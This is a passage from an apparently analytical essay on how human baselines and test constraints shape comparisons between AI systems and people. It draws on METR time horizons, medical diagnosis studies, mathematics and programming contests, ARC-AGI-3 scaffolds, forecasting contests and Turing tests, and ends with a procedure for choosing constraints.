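Here h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β describes how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the horizon at 80% reliability is only about 71 minutes.

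The current version of the measure, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), uses 228 tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as of October 2026. METR had last logged an update in May, so the list leaves out later models.

| Model | 50% horizon (95% confidence interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
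| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours |

Measuring tasks in human time can still involve a time limit. *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* describes METR's original method, in which people had to stop after eight hours but the models had no time limit. METR calculated a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of only the people who succeeded.

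Measuring a task's length using only the people who finish within a time limit can make a hard task look shorter than it is. Suppose four people would need 1, 2, 4 and 16 hours to finish a task, and the slowest runs out of time. The geometric mean for the other three is two hours, but with the fourth person's 16 hours included it would be about 3.4. A model that completes the task therefore gets credit for a two-hour task.

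People who have to stop after eight hours also can't show how long a 20-hour task takes. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The current set has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. The two longest horizons in the table fall in this range, so they depend heavily on those estimates.

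The confidence intervals do not cover this uncertainty, because METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and the model's attempts while leaving the human times unchanged. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. If the estimates for long tasks were all twice as high as they should be, the intervals would not show the error.

### Newcomers and insiders

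A task's length also depends on whom METR times. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long to fix real problems in METR's own software as its maintainers did. The contractors could program but did not know the code. A maintainer may remember which file causes a certain error, while a newcomer might spend a morning finding it.

If people finished every task five times as fast, every task length would fall to a fifth, and by the formula so would the time horizon, h. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon would drop from 12 hours to 2.4 hours with no change to the model. If people were 18 times as fast, it would be 40 minutes. The actual shift for METR's standard tasks is probably smaller, because many of them require little knowledge of a particular codebase.

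This kind of shift divides every horizon by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of models nor the rate at which their horizons double. But the maintainers' speed advantage may grow with the length of the task. Suppose they are five times as fast on tasks that take contractors one hour and 18 times as fast on tasks that take contractors 16 hours. If a model's horizon rises from one hour to 16 in contractor time, it doubles four times. In maintainer time, it rises from 12 minutes to about 53, just over two doublings, so progress would look about half as fast.

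Which group to use depends on the claim. An AI agent opening a codebase for the first time knows as little about it as the contractor does, so the contractor is the fairer comparison for programming skill. A company deciding whether to give its maintainers' work to an agent should compare the agent with the maintainers, because their familiarity with the code is part of what makes them good at the job. The company could also give the agent notes on the code and a record of past repairs, and see how much of the gap remains.

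Medical researchers can avoid a similar choice between levels of experience by testing more than one. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compared an agent called MIRA with two groups of physicians, who worked under the same conditions as the agent. One group consisted of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of practice. The other ranged from a doctor who had just passed the licensing exam to a specialist with 15 years' experience. If an AI system beats both groups by a similar margin, the choice of physicians matters little. If it beats only the less experienced group, readers know that its lead doesn't extend to the more experienced one.

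### Reference works

Microsoft's research on medical diagnosis shows how much a ban on tools can lower a human baseline. Its system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has one language model play five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors the cost, and the fifth checks the work for errors.

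*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested doctors and AI systems on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and reveals only what the diagnostician requests. If the diagnostician orders a test that is not in the file, this model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was not useful.

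The human baseline came from 21 general physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. They used the same interface as the AI but could not consult search engines, language models or other online medical sources. They diagnosed 19.9% of the cases correctly, and the best physician reached 41%. MAI-DxO reached about 80% in one configuration and 85.5% in the most accurate one.

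Nori and colleagues had good reasons to ban physicians from looking things up. The journal publishes its cases online, so a physician could have found the answer by searching for the symptoms. Some search engines also display AI-generated summaries, so the human baseline would have partly measured AI. But they acknowledge that doctors are free to look things up at work. A language model has already learned from a great deal of medical writing in training, and testers cannot stop it from drawing on that.

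In October 2026, Microsoft published a new version of the study in *Science*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that on the journal's cases, physicians scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and online sources, while MAI-DxO scored 83%. The study added a set of more typical cases from emergency departments, on which MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

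The two versions differed in more than the ban on references. Several of the details below come from 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the *Science* study.

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* study |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 17 in primary care and four hospital generalists | Mainly general practice and general internal medicine |
| Physicians' accuracy on hard cases | 19.9% without references | 22% without references, 36% with them |
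| Physicians' estimated costs per case | $2,963 | $4,725 with references |
| Model behind MAI-DxO | OpenAI's o3 | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| MAI-DxO's accuracy on hard cases | 81.9% without a budget | 83.2% |
| Other cases | None | 325 emergency cases |

The new model changed the comparison little, since MAI-DxO's accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. Giving the physicians references had a much larger effect. The 2025 preprint reported that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as the physicians, and the 2026 ratio is 3.8 without references and 2.3 with them. References reduce MAI-DxO's lead from 61 percentage points to 47, a little under a quarter.

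References may have helped both by reminding doctors of rare diseases and by suggesting further tests. The physicians with references in 2026 spent more per case than those without them in 2025, and in the preprint, physicians who spent more tended to be more accurate. A doctor searching online might also find the published case itself, which would make the human baseline too high. The 2025 ban was meant to prevent this.

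MAI-DxO keeps most of its lead after the change, which is strong evidence that it is better at these cases than a general physician working alone. But that may not be the right comparison, because a generalist who suspects an unusual cancer would normally refer the patient to a specialist, and no single doctor masters every field that the journal's cases cover. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should instead be compared with a whole hospital team. The *Science* study did not include teams of specialists.

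The panel of five that MAI-DxO simulates accounts for only 4.3 points of its 47-point lead over physicians working alone, since GPT-5 scored 78.9% without the panel, according to 凤凰网. The model's breadth of knowledge matters more. This breadth is part of the ability being tested if the claim is that AI can diagnose rare diseases. But to show that AI reasons better than doctors from the same facts, researchers would need cases involving diseases that both sides know, because breadth is an irrelevant advantage for that claim.

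The choice of cases also affects the lead. The journal selects cases for being difficult and instructive, and none of the patients in the preprint was healthy. A doctor's ordinary skill includes recognising when nothing serious is wrong, which the physicians could not show on those cases. MAI-DxO did about as well on the emergency cases as on the hard ones, but the physicians did better than they had on the hard ones, so the lead fell to 33 points.

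### Pay and effort

Human participants also need a reason to try. A contractor can quit a task she decides is not worth her time, an option that tests usually don't give an AI system. Competitors at olympiads and in forecasting contests have prizes or reputations at stake, but most paid participants have only their fee.

METR paid people extra for speed or success, and giving up counted as a failure. Suppose a contractor has spent two hours on a problem, thinks it needs six more, and rates her chance of solving it at one in four. If the bonus for success is $200, her expected gain is $50 for six more hours of work, and it would be reasonable to stop. The researchers would record a failure, even though she might have carried on and succeeded if the bonus had been $2,000.

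The limits placed on the people tested matter most when researchers use people's success rates as well as their times. The blog post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes an alternative to METR's fixed 50% threshold. It fits separate success curves to the human and model results, and defines the horizon as the longest task length at which the model is more reliable than people. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

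The idea has an obvious appeal. People also fail at long tasks, so it is odd to say that a model falls short of them because it succeeds only half the time. The weakness is that the answer depends on where two shallow curves meet. If the model's curve has the values h₁ and β₁ and the human curve has h₂ and β₂, they cross at

crossing length = (h₁^β₁ / h₂^β₂)^(1 / (β₁ − β₂))

When the curves are almost equally steep, β₁ − β₂ is close to zero, so a small change in the human results moves the crossing a long way. In an invented example, a model has an h of 4 hours and a β of 0.60, while people have an h of 2 hours and a β of 0.50. The curves cross at 128 hours. If the human β is 0.55, people's success rate on eight-hour tasks drops only from 33% to 32%, but the crossing moves to 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

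Real estimates are just as unstable. One discussion of the proposal is titled *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a figure equal to more than 800,000 years. In that discussion, the proposal's author accepts that METR's participants were not especially well motivated. If motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The author replies that the forecast for reaching human level changes much less, from early 2026 to late 2026. That is a fair defence of the forecast, but the horizons this method produces are still of little use without better data on people.

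Better pay could move the two measures in opposite directions. If it persuaded slow workers to finish hard tasks instead of giving up, their times would enter the average, so the tasks would count as longer and METR's horizon would rise for a model that solved them. The same workers would raise the human success rate, which would shorten the horizon defined by the crossing point. If better pay made everyone work faster, METR's horizon would fall too. Nobody can predict the net effect without an experiment, such as randomly assigning contractors a small or a large bonus.

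Instructions can affect effort as much as money does. Nori and colleagues set no time limit on their physicians but asked them to complete as many cases as possible. On average, each physician completed 36 cases and spent 11.8 minutes on each, though a hospital might investigate such a case for days. If the physicians had been asked to solve five cases as well as they could, they might have spent an hour on each and scored higher.

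Researchers could check how workload affects physicians' accuracy by giving some a quota of cases and others only a few cases with no time limit. They should also look at how accuracy changes over a session, since someone on her thirtieth case may be tired. A study of doctors' underlying ability should remove fatigue and haste, but a study of how doctors perform in a crowded emergency department should keep them, because a rested physician with unlimited time would be a less realistic baseline there.

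Low effort among paid participants differs from the deliberate underperformance that worries officials in disability sport, because participants usually gain nothing from a low score. However, the people who choose the baseline may benefit when humans score low. A company advertising a model has a reason to compare it with tired amateurs. When the test concerns a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of biological weapons, the company may instead have a reason to choose strong experts, because they make the model look less alarming.

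### Reporting the conditions

Researchers often don't report these choices, which leaves readers unable to judge them. *HumanVQA* (2026) audits 101 tests for AI models that interpret images. The original reports for 49 of the tests included a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave their screen resolution. A person who glances at a blurred picture may score very differently from one who can study an enlarged version for ten minutes, and readers of the other reports cannot tell which conditions applied.

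In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues drew up a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, from recruiting participants to analysing their results. They used it to assess 115 baselines in evaluations of AI models. They criticised reports that describe a model as better than the average human without defining how expert those humans were. "Average" could refer to the general public or to people with doctorates in the subject, and a model could beat one group and lose to the other.

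That criticism reappears in McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. They developed it with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. It asks a developer that uses a human baseline to disclose:

- who the people were and how the developer recruited them;
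- how well they did, and how their test differed from the AI's;
- how the developer elicited their performance, which could include the time, resources and incentives they had.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be unsuitable or impractical, and offer another point of comparison.

The requirement to describe differences between the two tests matters because developers sometimes alter a test for the model. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. OpenAI turned them into open-ended questions when it tested o3, to make them harder and more realistic. A human baseline from the multiple-choice version would no longer be a fair comparison. With four options, a person who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 70%, while a model with the same knowledge would score 60%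 on the open-ended version and seem to be ten points behind.

STREAM also asks developers to report results under alternative conditions. Those results could include human scores with and without references, as in the *Science* study, or at two different time limits. If some details might help people misuse a model, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it.

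*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three spring 2025 reports on leading models with the criteria in the STREAM standard. All three developers reported some of the recommended details, but they reported many inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests, so a developer could follow it fully and still use an inappropriate baseline, such as hurried students. But a reader who knew that the participants were students, and how long they had, could at least discount the result. For example, Nori and colleagues' preprint reported the ban on references and the reasons for it, so readers in 2025 could already see that "four times as accurate" applied only to a comparison with physicians working from memory.

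## Language models in examinations, contests and interactive benchmarks

Examinations and contests save researchers from having to recruit a human baseline. The people who enter them are usually skilled and want to do well, and the organisers already have rules about time, tools and outside help. But they wrote those rules for humans. They ban textbooks and whispering because students might try both, but they did not need a rule against running 30 copies of a contestant, which is possible with an AI model.

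### Gold medals in mathematics

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), secondary-school students work alone with pen and paper on six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for a gold medal. That year 67 of the 630 students won gold.

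Both companies kept close to the students' conditions. OpenAI's model had the same two sessions and the official problem statements, with no tools or internet, according to its researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Willison (2025) points out that neither company used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, because it would have counted as a tool. A year earlier, Google's system needed two to three days of computation to reach a silver-medal score, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. That system also used Lean, and people had to translate the problems into Lean's formal language.

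The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, explained on Mastodon that July why such details matter. He imagined a team leader who changes the format for the six students on a national team. She might give them several days per problem, or rewrite the problems in a form they find easier. She might let them use computer algebra and the internet, let them work together, or steer them away from dead ends. She could then submit only the best of their solutions and, if none was good, withdraw the team without disclosing that it had taken part. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that could not count on a bronze medal under the normal rules might reliably win gold under some of these changes. Tao was therefore wary of comparing results when teams had chosen their own test conditions.

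The 2025 conditions ruled out extra days, rewritten problems and outside tools, but they did not rule out parallel work or choosing the best of several solutions. OpenAI did not enter officially and hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, so it could have said nothing if its model had done badly. Google had agreed with the organisers beforehand that the olympiad's own judges would mark its solutions.

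Stricter conditions would not have made the medals much more informative, because that year's problems were a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. No problem fell in between to show how far the models had advanced. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad problems. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) mentions that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

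### One clock, many copies

If a developer runs 32 copies of a model for the four and a half hours that a student works, the copies do 144 hours of work in total, and each may also write much faster than a person. Tao compared this to putting the students in an expensive machine in which months pass for them before the session ends.

If each attempt has a chance p of solving a problem, and the attempts are independent, then

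chance that at least one of n attempts is right = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that solves a problem 10% of the time would produce at least one correct solution in 32 attempts about 97% of the time. It also has to select a correct one, since choosing at random would return its chance to 10%. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* compares this "best-of-n" strategy to several students working separately and handing in the best solution any of them found.

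Spotting a flawed proof is a mathematical skill, so the selection step is arguably part of the skill being tested. The extra attempts are not, at least if the claim is that the model is as good as one student. Extra attempts also don't help with a problem the model has no chance of solving. Google's model explored several lines of reasoning in parallel and still failed the sixth problem.

How a system uses extra computation can matter more than how many attempts it makes. The publicly available model Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 31.6% of the points on the 2025 IMO problems by choosing the best of 32 attempts. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had it repeatedly check and correct its own proofs, and it solved five of the six problems. In an early version they also gave it hints, such as suggesting induction for one problem,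 which is close to the steering Tao described.

Nobody knows how much computing power is equivalent to a student's effort, so any cap on it would be arbitrary. Developers could instead report the average score for a single attempt, how the score rises with more attempts, and how much computing power each extra point requires. Neither company published the amount of computing power behind its 2025 medal.

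### Programming contests

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three students shares one computer for five hours, which limits how much the students can work in parallel. At the World Finals in September 2025, the best human team solved 11 of the 12 problems. OpenAI's system solved all 12, and Google's solved 10.

| Entry | Time | Attempts and selection | Tools | Problems solved |
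|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2024, Google | Two to three days | Searched for proofs that Lean would accept | Lean, with problems translated by people | 4 of 6 |
| IMO 2025, OpenAI | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Number of attempts not published | None | 5 of 6 |
| IMO 2025, Google | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Several lines of reasoning in parallel | No Lean | 5 of 6 |
| ICPC 2025, OpenAI | Five hours | Two models wrote solutions and one of them chose what to submit | No purpose-built software around the models | 12 of 12 |
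| ICPC 2025, Google | Five hours | Several agents wrote solutions and improved them using one another's attempts | Terminals for running code | 10 of 12 |

The one-computer rule makes three students take turns at the keyboard, but it has no equivalent for Google's agents, which could all run code at once. The penalty for wrong answers applies better to AI systems. A team that eventually solves a problem has 20 minutes added to its time for each failed submission, so a system that produces hundreds of candidate solutions cannot submit them all without penalty. OpenAI's system solved 11 problems on the first try and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

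One contest at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July 2025 gave competitors ten hours to work on a single optimisation problem. A perfect answer was out of reach, so the organisers ranked programs by the quality of their solutions. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, finished first, and OpenAI's system finished second, ahead of the other 11 finalists. Dębiak said afterwards that he was exhausted and had slept about ten hours in three days. The system had the advantage in speed and stamina, so neither can explain its loss. Dębiak probably found a better approach, although one problem is a small sample.

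### Counting actions instead of time

Unlike contest problems, the games in ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, come without instructions. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions do not help. The designers also avoided words, numbers and familiar objects, which reduces the benefit of a model's wide knowledge.

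ARC-AGI-3 counts actions instead of limiting time. The score for each completed level is

level score = (actions in the human baseline / actions by the AI)²

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* counts only moves that affect the game as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. The scoring method caps the reward for beating the baseline and gives later levels more weight.

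This works as an experience constraint. It penalises a system that tries everything and rewards one that learns a game from little experience. But it doesn't limit thinking, so a model can consider hundreds of moves before making one. The human testers had 90 minutes for about nine games, and ARC Prize paid them less than $18 per game even if they completed every one. In its highest-scoring run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $340 per game, judging by the total in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

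The score also depends on which person supplies the baseline. At first this was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize later switched to roughly the median player among those who completed the level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives luck as one reason, because in at least one level an early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach. Suppose five people finish a level in 10, 12, 20, 25 and 40 actions, and a model takes 24. The model scores 25% under the old rule and 69% under the new one.

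Neither baseline describes an average person, because both leave out people who failed the level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 60% could therefore do better than most people and still look far below "human level".

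### The same model in a different scaffold

A language model needs software around it to play a game. This *scaffold*, which ARC Prize calls a harness, sends the model each new screen, carries out its moves and controls what information it can retain. A scaffold can also supply tools or advice.

At launch, the foundation's official scores came from a very plain scaffold, and no leading model scored above 0.5%. The foundation wanted models to approach the games as its testers had, with no briefing or tools. Its early experiments supported this choice. With a scaffold that researchers had built after studying a few of the games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The scaffold apparently contained a strategy that suited the first game, so part of the skill came from the researchers.

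However, the plain scaffold also removed the model's access to its earlier reasoning, while every human tester could remember theirs. OpenAI found that the scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old history instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text.

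OpenAI's objection is a good one, although the company had an obvious interest in a higher score. The human testers had no scratch pad but could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a model that keeps its reasoning is the closer match for a comparison with people. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it left out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That policy is sensible for comparing models with one another. ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of scaffold and labels them separately.

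| Model | Games | Plain scaffold | Richer scaffold | What the richer scaffold added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% | Retained reasoning and summaries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 95.35% | Programs that model each game, and second attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Semi-private | 62.7% | 98.6% | The developer's memory features |
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | Semi-private | 17.5% | 98.0% | The developer's memory features |
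| Gemini 4 Argon | ARC-AGI-3 | 49.8% | 97.5% | The developer's memory features |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 70.3% | 100% | The developer's memory features |

The last two rows come from Faisal's report on the December 2026 results. In the plain scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, more than ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, so which model looks best at these games depends on the column.

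Reasoning effort affected GPT-6 Astra's scores much less when the model had the memory features. Depending on effort, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the plain scaffold, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the memory features. Extra reasoning seems to have mattered mainly because the model kept losing the reasoning it had already done. At maximum effort with the memory features, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

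The jump to 95.35% is harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan its moves. They also reran every game that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, which is a mild form of best-of-n. The games they used were the public ones, which anyone can study, and the foundation has shown that a scaffold can score 100% on those by replaying human moves.

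Other scaffolds change what a model sees. The one that won ARC Prize's first milestone prize turned the state of the game into variables in a Python program. In tests of computer use, a scaffold can add a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with GPT-4V, which completed 5.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 12.2% when it also had the list. GPT-4V is long obsolete, but the comparison shows how much of an agent's failure can come from trouble reading the screen. When AI systems began finishing Pokémon games in 2025, some had scaffolds that read the game's memory and drew maps for them. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished *Pokémon FireRed* from the picture alone, which is much closer to how a child plays it.

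### Forecasting against different people

Forecasting contests need fewer rules about tools, because nobody can look up the answer to a question about the future. Their results depend heavily on which forecasters the AI is compared with.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines on the forecasting site Metaculus. No AI had won it before, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). Metaculus also compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026). Journalists could therefore accurately report either that AI beats human forecasters or that it has yet to overtake them.

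Averaging may explain much of the difference. If ten forecasters each miss by about ten percentage points and their errors are independent, the average of their forecasts misses by only about three. A bot could beat every professional individually and still lose to the team. Averaging probably helps the bots less, because many of them use the same few models and make the same mistakes. The Cup also rewards forecasting every question on the day it opens and updating whenever there is news. A bot can do this, but most of the people have jobs that limit their time.

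Metaculus scores its comparisons on a logarithmic scale, roughly

lead = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

where each probability is the one given to what actually happened. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals ahead by 20 points, which means they typically gave the true outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did. A lead of 0.26 points corresponds to about 0.3% more.

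Scaffolds seem to matter less here than in ARC-AGI-3, at least for search. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but searched for information differently. Their scores differed no more than chance would produce. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey*, based on 39 developers, concluded that scaffolding matters much more once everyone uses a leading model. Both findings can be right, because search is only one part of a scaffold. But the survey is weaker evidence, since developers who made good choices may also have been more careful in other ways.

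Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people chosen for their outstanding forecasting records. But the institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since, a method it admits becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company that employs the superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI tied to market prices will follow the market even when it overreacts. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, and it concedes that its own experience comparing AI with superforecasters is a small sample. New forecasts from the superforecasters on the same questions would be better evidence than either argument.

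### What a Turing test hides from the judge

In a Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both. Any difference can give the machine away, so each constraint determines which differences the judge can notice.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing chose typed messages for his test so that a machine would not fail for lacking a human face or voice. He also saw that a machine's speed or accuracy could reveal that it was not human. In his sample conversation, the answer to an addition problem arrives after about 30 seconds and is wrong. Modern researchers often delay a model's replies in proportion to their length so that it seems to type at a human speed.

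Delaying a model's replies hides its speed, but hiding its breadth of knowledge and perfect spelling requires the model to write differently. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges exchanged messages with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

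A perfect imitation would score 50%, because judges would be guessing. The model scored 73%, so it matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. The score is a good measure of how convincingly the model can play a role, but weak evidence of intelligence, since the persona doubled the score without making the model more capable.

The five-minute limit favours the machine because the judge has time for only a few questions, too few to reveal whether the model contradicts itself over an hour or forgets what it said at the start. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports that a model that passed a simple version of the test failed a more demanding one. The two versions differed in several ways, including the length of the conversations and access to the internet, so the result does not show how much the extra time contributed. Varying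 only the length of the conversation, from five minutes to an hour or more, would show when judges begin to tell the model from a human.

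## How to choose a constraint, with a worked example

An evaluator who chooses a constraint before deciding which claim to test may test the wrong thing. The table sets out one possible procedure. Most of its steps come from disability sport, comparative psychology and test theory. Steps marked as inferences in the last column extend a source's reasoning beyond what the source proposes. The order of the steps is also an inference.

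| Step | What the evaluator does | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Writes down what the result is supposed to show | Tweedy and Vanlandewijck, who want every classification system to have an unambiguous purpose |
| 2. List the factors | Lists every difference that could affect the score | Canaan and colleagues' dimensions of fairness |
| 3. Sort the factors | Decides which belong to the target competence | Messick's idea of construct-irrelevant variance |
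| 4. Measure them | Measures each irrelevant factor in the people and in the AI, separately from the task | Tweedy and Vanlandewijck's tests of impairment; using such tests on AI is an inference |
| 5. Vary each limit | Tries several settings across the range found in people | Bitterman's systematic variation; using the human range is an inference |
| 6. Combine the limits | Tests them together as well as separately | Bitterman's warning that variables interact |
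| 7. Allow adaptation | Retrains the AI under the limits, or gives people time to practise | Mann and Ravensbergen on simulated impairments; retraining is an inference |
| 8. Report every result | Publishes the whole curve and the unconstrained score | McCaslin and colleagues on alternative test conditions; publishing the curve is an inference |

### From the claim to the list of factors

A claim can be about something the evaluator measures directly, which *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls a *criterion*, or about an ability behind it, which the paper calls a *construct*. If a system solves olympiad problems accurately, concluding that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert takes stronger evidence than concluding that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. Similarly, "this agent beats experts under tournament rules" is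 about a criterion and needs no limits beyond the tournament's own, but "this agent plans better than experts" is about a construct, so the evaluator has to rule out other reasons for its wins.

Evidence for one claim may not support the next. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that even good evidence of a capability does not establish how a system will perform in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises evaluators to state the population, the test procedure and the decision at stake before they treat a difference in scores as a difference in capability.

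To find the relevant factors, evaluators can borrow a method from research on vision impairment. Mann and Ravensbergen suggest breaking a sport into subtasks and asking athletes which ones their impairment makes difficult. Athletes who lost their sight after taking up the sport are especially helpful because they have done it with and without sight. An evaluator of a game-playing agent could similarly ask professionals who have played against it which of its actions seemed impossible for a person.

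The list should include factors that favour the people. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) tested people and AI agents on tasks that continue in real time, a rule that looks neutral. People succeeded at 72.0% of the games, while the best agent succeeded at 31.7%. Most of the models needed more than a second to respond, so this result reflects slow responses as well as poor play. On web tasks, the agents did better than people, helped by their knowledge and by how quickly they took in detailed instructions.

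No measurement can settle whether a factor belongs to the target competence. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, treat this as a social science problem and want people with different kinds of expertise to help debate what a concept means. Tweedy and Vanlandewijck likewise want athletes, coaches and classifiers to help decide how severe an impairment must be for entry, because more than one answer can be reasonable. The evaluator should record the decision before seeing any results. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report which results would have overturned their conclusions, and whether they specified those results in advance.

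### Checking what a limit removes

A limit can remove more than the evaluator intended. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by querying a database. One of its tools translated requests into the database's query language. The agent could see the real names of the tables and columns only in these translations, so removing the tool also removed its access to the names.

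To separate the two, the researchers built a version in which the agent could look up the names but had no translator. The effect of the tool then splits into two parts:

success with tool − success without = (with tool − with lookup) + (with lookup − without either)

In one set of tests with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent did 6.6 percentage points better with the tool than without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The translator itself lowered success by 18.3 points and access to the names raised it by 24.9, so the two effects mostly cancelled out. Khoeurn and colleagues also checked the agent's logs to find which names it saw in each version, instead of assuming that the lookup supplied the same information.

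Evaluators can also check a limit after imposing it. Mann and Ravensbergen would add a new eyesight test to classification only if results then depended less on how impaired the athletes were. By the same reasoning, an agent with a human-like delay should no longer win most exchanges that depend purely on who reacts first. If it still does, the delay is probably too short, or the agent has another way of responding early.

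### Testing limits together

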